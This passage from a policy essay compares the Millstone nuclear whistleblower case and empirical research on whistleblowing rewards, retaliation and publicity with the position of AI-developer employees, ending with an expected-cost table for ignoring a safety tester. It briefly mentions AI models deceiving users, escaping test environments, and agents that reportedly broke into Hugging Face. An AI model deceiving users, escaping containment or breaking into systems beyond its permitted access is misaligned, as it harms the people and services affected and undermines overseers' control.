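In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, then its largest, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison*. Almost half of it was for leaving known problems uncorrected. One violation concerned the pool, where the company had omitted small holes that keep a pipe from siphoning the water out. It noticed only in August 1995, the month of the petition. In May 1999 the NRC cited four violations for the early fuel transfers but did not fine the company, because three were too old to fine and the agency thought the long shutdown had already forced the company to reform.

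The company also pleaded guilty to 25 federal violations and agreed to pay $10 million. That case concerned pollution and falsified qualifications for reactor operators, so it does not count as a result of the petition (Associated Press, *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*). Insurers agreed to pay another $25 million to settle shareholders' claims that managers had mishandled the nuclear programme (Public Utilities Fortnightly).

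Galatis received a worse performance review after he went to the NRC, and colleagues fell silent when he walked into meetings. One told him he was taking food from his daughter's mouth. The company moved George Betancourt, an engineer who had backed him, to another job. The vice president said he knew of no harassment. Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement and trained to become a pastor. He told Time that he wouldn't do it again if he had the choice.

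The NRC did little for individual employees even after it had turned against the company. In 1999 its reviewers found a basis for discrimination claims in two of three Millstone cases but recommended no enforcement because the company had apparently fixed the wider problem (Nuclear Regulatory Commission).

### What an AI employee would have to work with

Galatis could compare the operators' logs with two numbers, 150 and 250 hours. An employee of a large AI developer can sometimes compare her company's conduct with the safety framework that SB 53 makes it publish. Northeast Utilities also wrote its own safety analysis, but it needed the NRC's approval to make full loads normal, and that took 15 weeks. The bigger difference is that an AI developer can rewrite its framework without such approval. In both industries, people can disagree about what the written rules mean. The NRC had to decide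 whether "abnormal" meant "rare", and OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

No American AI law provides for a petition like Galatis's, which an official with power over the product must answer in writing. The EU AI Office must reply to insiders, normally within three months, while the NRC finished answering Galatis in July 1999, almost four years after he wrote. But the AI Office replies privately, which protects the employee and gives reporters nothing to follow. Galatis gave up his anonymity and got publicity in return, which he needed because American courts generally won't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

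The licence mattered most, because once Millstone 1 had stopped, the NRC could keep it shut by withholding permission, and the company had to make the case for restarting it. The Federal Aviation Administration has similar power over new aircraft. An American AI developer needs no permission to release a model, so a regulator or a plaintiff has to make the case for stopping it, and the release can go ahead during any delay. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it too has to act first. Licensing does not guarantee that a regulator will be vigilant, though. The NRC let the early transfers continue for years while the plant was running, and its power helped Galatis only when the reactor was off and the public was watching. AI models have no equivalent of a refuelling shutdown, but a law could require approval before each new model is released.

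Galatis also had expert support. Holtec could calculate the temperature of the pool from undisputed physics, and even consultants the company had hired to answer him ended up agreeing with him. Researchers cannot calculate in the same way how often a new model will deceive its users or escape from a test environment, so they have to test it, usually with the developer's permission. Galatis also had help from a lawyer who had already fought the same company and a group with ten years' experience. AI employees have only some of this kind of support.

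Publicity worked at Millstone because it embarrassed the NRC, which already had the power to act. Journalists could embarrass OSHA just as badly over a dangerous model, but OSHA cannot take a model off the market. The danger at Millstone was also concentrated around the plant. Residents held meetings and complained to their own senators and representative, who had every reason to question the NRC. A dangerous model might harm people anywhere, so no particular town has the same reason to organise against it.

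Galatis also benefited from how little the plant changed. The company had refuelled the reactor in much the same way since 1974, so a complaint that took three years to reach the public still concerned the same pool and reactor. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in those three years. The NRC supervised about 110 reactors, all fixed in place, and assigned inspectors to each site, whereas a developer can release a model in a day. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers faster than any utility could repair a reactor. But if the developer has published the model's weights, other people can copy them and keep running the model after the developer withdraws it.

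## What studies of whistleblowing in other industries measured

Millstone is a single case, and people remember it because so much followed from the petition. Researchers have also studied whistleblowing statistically, mostly on accounting fraud and workplace safety, where they can count fines and injuries. None of these studies measured whether an AI developer delayed or withdrew a model, so their value here depends on how closely AI developers resemble the companies studied.

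### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first exposed corporate frauds. They collected shareholder lawsuits against large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each of the 216 alleged frauds that remained, they searched about 800 news articles. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

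In these figures, the credit goes to whoever started the process. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter gets the credit, so 17% may be too low. The study also includes only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

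Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been pushed out of their jobs or had their duties significantly changed. This group was small, since the study identified only 27 employee whistleblowers in all.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowing with AI regulation in mind. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, then researched each one in news reports, interviews and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of them, and whistleblowing harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57%. The percentages are ranges because the evidence in some cases was unclear.

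All 30 people got their warnings out, and most became well known. The retaliation figure could therefore be too high, because reporters like stories about persecuted employees, or too low, because employees whose companies silenced them early would never have made the lists.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That was fast enough in most of these cases, because the wrongdoing was usually continuous and typically lasted about three years. A year's delay would be slow at an AI developer that can replace a model in seven weeks.

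### Whether rewards bring people forward

Dyck and colleagues found the clearest evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud by comparing industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often earn a reward through a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other industry characteristics. A smaller proportion of shareholder suits against healthcare companies were frivolous, which is some evidence against the worry that rewards encourage baseless accusations.

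The rewards were very uncertain. Dyck and colleagues report that successful qui tam whistleblowers collected $46.7 million on average, but that average covers only three payments, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The cases took five to ten years.

Some evidence suggests that such suits also change what companies do. The most striking result in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, a review of this research (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021), comes from the economist Jetson Leder-Luis. He studied four large qui tam settlements over claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. For each, he compared spending on the kind of care involved in the suit with spending on a mix of similar kinds of care. He estimated that the four cases deterred more than $18 billion of spending in their first five years, on average 6.7 times the settlements. But he chose large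 cases that had ended in settlements, so a typical suit probably deters less.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo also describe less encouraging evidence from a laboratory experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017). Rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who interacted only once, but had limited effects when the same people interacted repeatedly. Colleagues at an AI developer also interact repeatedly, since they work together for years and often meet again at the next company.

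In Beri and Baker's sample, money appeared to motivate 27% of the whistleblowers, while at least 87% had moral reasons. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have earned them a reward, so this doesn't show that rewards are unimportant. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers more than the 10–30% of the penalty that the SEC pays, unless the penalties are very large, because AI researchers may be giving up lucrative careers. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

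But a reward set as a percentage of the penalty is small when the penalty is small. SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers, and if it gave a whistleblower 30% of its largest penalty, she would receive $300,000, far less than the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Equity also gives employees a reason to keep quiet even if nobody threatens them, since a warning that delays a product may reduce the value of their shares.

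### Fear of reprisals and the limits of anonymity

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, to test whether fear of job loss keeps workers quiet. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The number of violations and penalties rose too, so the additional complaints were not all groundless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

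The researchers observed unemployment benefits and complaints but not fear, which they reasonably inferred was the link between them. But such benefits would do little for most AI researchers. California's maximum has long been $450 a week, which is trivial to someone with millions of dollars in unvested equity. Protecting equity would be a closer equivalent, and OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel former employees' equity probably did more for them than higher benefits could have.

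Many AI researchers are foreign citizens whose visas depend on their employer. A working paper on immigrants, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, concludes that deterring workers from complaining makes workplaces less safe. Low-paid immigrants have less bargaining power than these researchers, but losing a job can threaten both groups' right to stay in the country.

Dyck and colleagues compared frauds before and after the accounting scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found no evidence that the Act's protection for employees had any effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after a new professional standard made auditors more responsible for finding fraud. The data end in 2004, two years after Congress passed the Act, so the study could have missed a slow effect. Still, Moberly found that employees won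 very few of the early cases, and a law that rarely helps employees is unlikely to encourage many of them to report fraud.

Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure partly to their choice of famous cases and partly to stress, which may have led people to make poor decisions. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 37% of employees concealed their identity, or 45% according to the paper's introduction.

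Many employees don't trust anonymous channels. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, cite a survey in which 59% of respondents believed their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously. Employees of an AI developer might well be right to believe this, since few people may know about a failed test.

### What companies do after a complaint

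An employee who speaks up may strengthen a regulator's case. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, used 934 allegations of financial misconduct from complaints filed with OSHA between 2002 and 2010, along with a second source, to identify which federal enforcement actions involved whistleblowers. Regulators began proceedings sooner in those actions, which ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences for executives than those without whistleblowers.

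In the published study, the predicted fine for a company was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. The authors advised caution because a few enormous penalties distort such averages. Whistleblowers may also come forward more often in the worst cases, which would attract large fines anyway, although the authors tried to control for this. In an earlier draft, the gap was $92.88 million, according to American University's *Benefits of Whistleblower Programs Outweigh Costs* (2014).

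A more basic limitation is that Call and colleagues studied only cases in which regulators had already acted. Their results suggest that an insider helps an agency that is able and willing to punish a company, but no federal agency has the power to punish a company for releasing a dangerous model.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) studied 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA from 2003 to 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. After the complaints, these companies reported their finances more accurately and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies. The effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

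This is the best statistical evidence that a retaliation complaint can change a company's conduct. The sample was not limited to companies whose employees won. Wilde's explanation, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint makes managers aware that the SEC or another agency may start looking at them more closely. That concern is reasonable, because OSHA must pass allegations of financial misconduct to the SEC.

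The companies were not chosen at random. Some may have been about to correct their accounts anyway, perhaps because of the same problems that led the employee to complain. The explanation also depends on OSHA passing the complaint to an agency with power over the conduct. After a complaint like Baig's, a publicly traded developer might become more careful about what it tells investors, but it would have less reason to delay a model, since there is no AI safety regulator to which OSHA could pass the complaint.

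Reports that stay inside the company may help too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) used records from a large supplier of reporting hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines. A large number of reports may therefore mean that employees trust the system, and an absence of reports does not show that a developer has no problems. But well-run companies may get more reports and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other.

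### Publicity, and how quickly it fades

OSHA has issued press releases about workplace safety violations only when the penalty exceeded a certain amount. Companies just above and just below that amount are otherwise much alike, so researchers can compare them almost as if OSHA had chosen at random which ones to publicise.

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about one company's violations, other workplaces improved their safety. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. According to Heese and Leonelli, he found that companies acted to avoid costly responses from their own workers. AI developers might respond similarly, since they depend heavily on staff who could leave for a competitor. But the companies Johnson studied were reacting to a penalty that OSHA had already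 imposed for breaking a specific rule.

Heese and Leonelli used the same cutoff to study whether press releases also encourage employees to send in tips. They examined 554 press releases and more than a million tips to OSHA between 2003 and 2023. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, or roughly 400 in all. OSHA carried out about 172 additional inspections based on these tips and found 845 additional violations.

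The increase disappeared after about six months. It was concentrated in states with high union membership and after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. When no news outlet covered the press release, there was no significant increase. California's attorney general will publish a summary of SB 53 reports only once a year, so any encouragement it gives may disappear well before the next one.

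The paper's estimate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries needs more caution. Its printed formula has injuries falling by 0.48%, which would mean between one and two injuries prevented. Preventing 144 would require a 48% fall.

Exposure can also hurt a company through its investors. In February 2008 the public learned that Heinrich Kieber had leaked customer files from LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein. Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*, found that Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion lost 2.2% of their stock-market value in the first four days, while banks with no known links lost nothing. Customers also moved deposits out of tax havens. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects.

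A 2.2% fall in OpenAI's reported $1.25 trillion valuation would be $27.5 billion, far more than any fine it is likely to face. But a leak may hurt an AI developer less than it hurt the banks, whose customers were paying for the secrecy that the leak destroyed. An AI developer's customers pay for a capable model, and a report that the model is dangerous may even suggest that it is powerful. OpenAI could still seek money at that valuation after the public learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

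### Harms that have not happened yet

The findings that are hardest to apply to AI are those about fraud and injuries that had already occurred. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases the wrongdoing was under way, so the whistleblower could point to it. A tester who thinks a model might escape next month can report only a probability. An official may wait for more evidence, and if the developer quietly fixes the problem, nobody can prove that the warning prevented anything. Researchers can't measure the effect of such warnings the way Leder-Luis measured a fall in Medicare spending, because they can't count disasters that never took place.

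There are also too few AI developers for this kind of research. Johnson could compare thousands of workplaces, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Even with a complete record of their employees' complaints and release dates, researchers probably couldn't separate the effect of a complaint from that of a failed test, a competitor's launch or a call from the White House. Most of the evidence will have to come from case studies.

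### An illustration: the cost of ignoring a tester

A simple calculation can still show whether a retaliation verdict is large enough to affect a release. The probabilities in this example are invented. In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. Suppose a company of that size is about to release a model when a tester asks for another month of tests. Existing customers would keep paying for the current model, so assume the delay would cost 1% of a month's revenue, about $39 million.

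The managers release the model on time and fire the tester, who has a 20% chance of winning a $10 million verdict. The expected cost is $2 million, which the company earns in about 22 minutes. Even if she were certain to win, the company would be $29 million better off than if it had waited. At a 20% chance, the verdict would have to be about $196 million before waiting became cheaper.

The company could avoid even that cost by releasing the model and letting her keep her job.

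Larger penalties, or an order against the model itself, would change the result. Each row below gives the expected cost of one consequence, which can be compared with the $39 million the company saves by not waiting.

| Possible consequence | Full cost | Expected cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation verdict | $10 million | $2 million |
| Largest SB 53 penalty for one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
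| Fine of 1% of revenue, as Gitau and colleagues propose for the federal bill | $470 million | $94 million |
| Largest EU fine, 3% of revenue | $1.41 billion | $282 million |
| Order keeping the model off the market for six months | $235 million | $47 million |

A 3% fine would outweigh the delay even if the chance of it were only 2.8%. This holds for a company of any size, because the fine and the assumed cost of the delay are both percentages of revenue. In practice, the EU bases its fine on the previous year's revenue, which helps fast-growing companies. If this company had earned $5 billion the year before, the largest fine would be $150 million and its expected cost $30 million, so releasing on time would still be cheaper. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum.

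The sum leaves out what the company might owe if the model hurt someone, which could exceed everything in the table. It also leaves out any motive managers have besides money, and some of them may share the tester's concern.

A mandatory delay would remove the company's reason to ignore her. If every developer had to finish the tests before release, firing the tester would save no time, and even the $2 million would be a reason to listen. But the rule would have to be hard to evade. If the company had a 50% chance of evading it, ignoring her would still save about $20 million on average. If the verdict were the only other risk, the company would gain by ignoring her unless it was about 95% certain that it would have to wait anyway.
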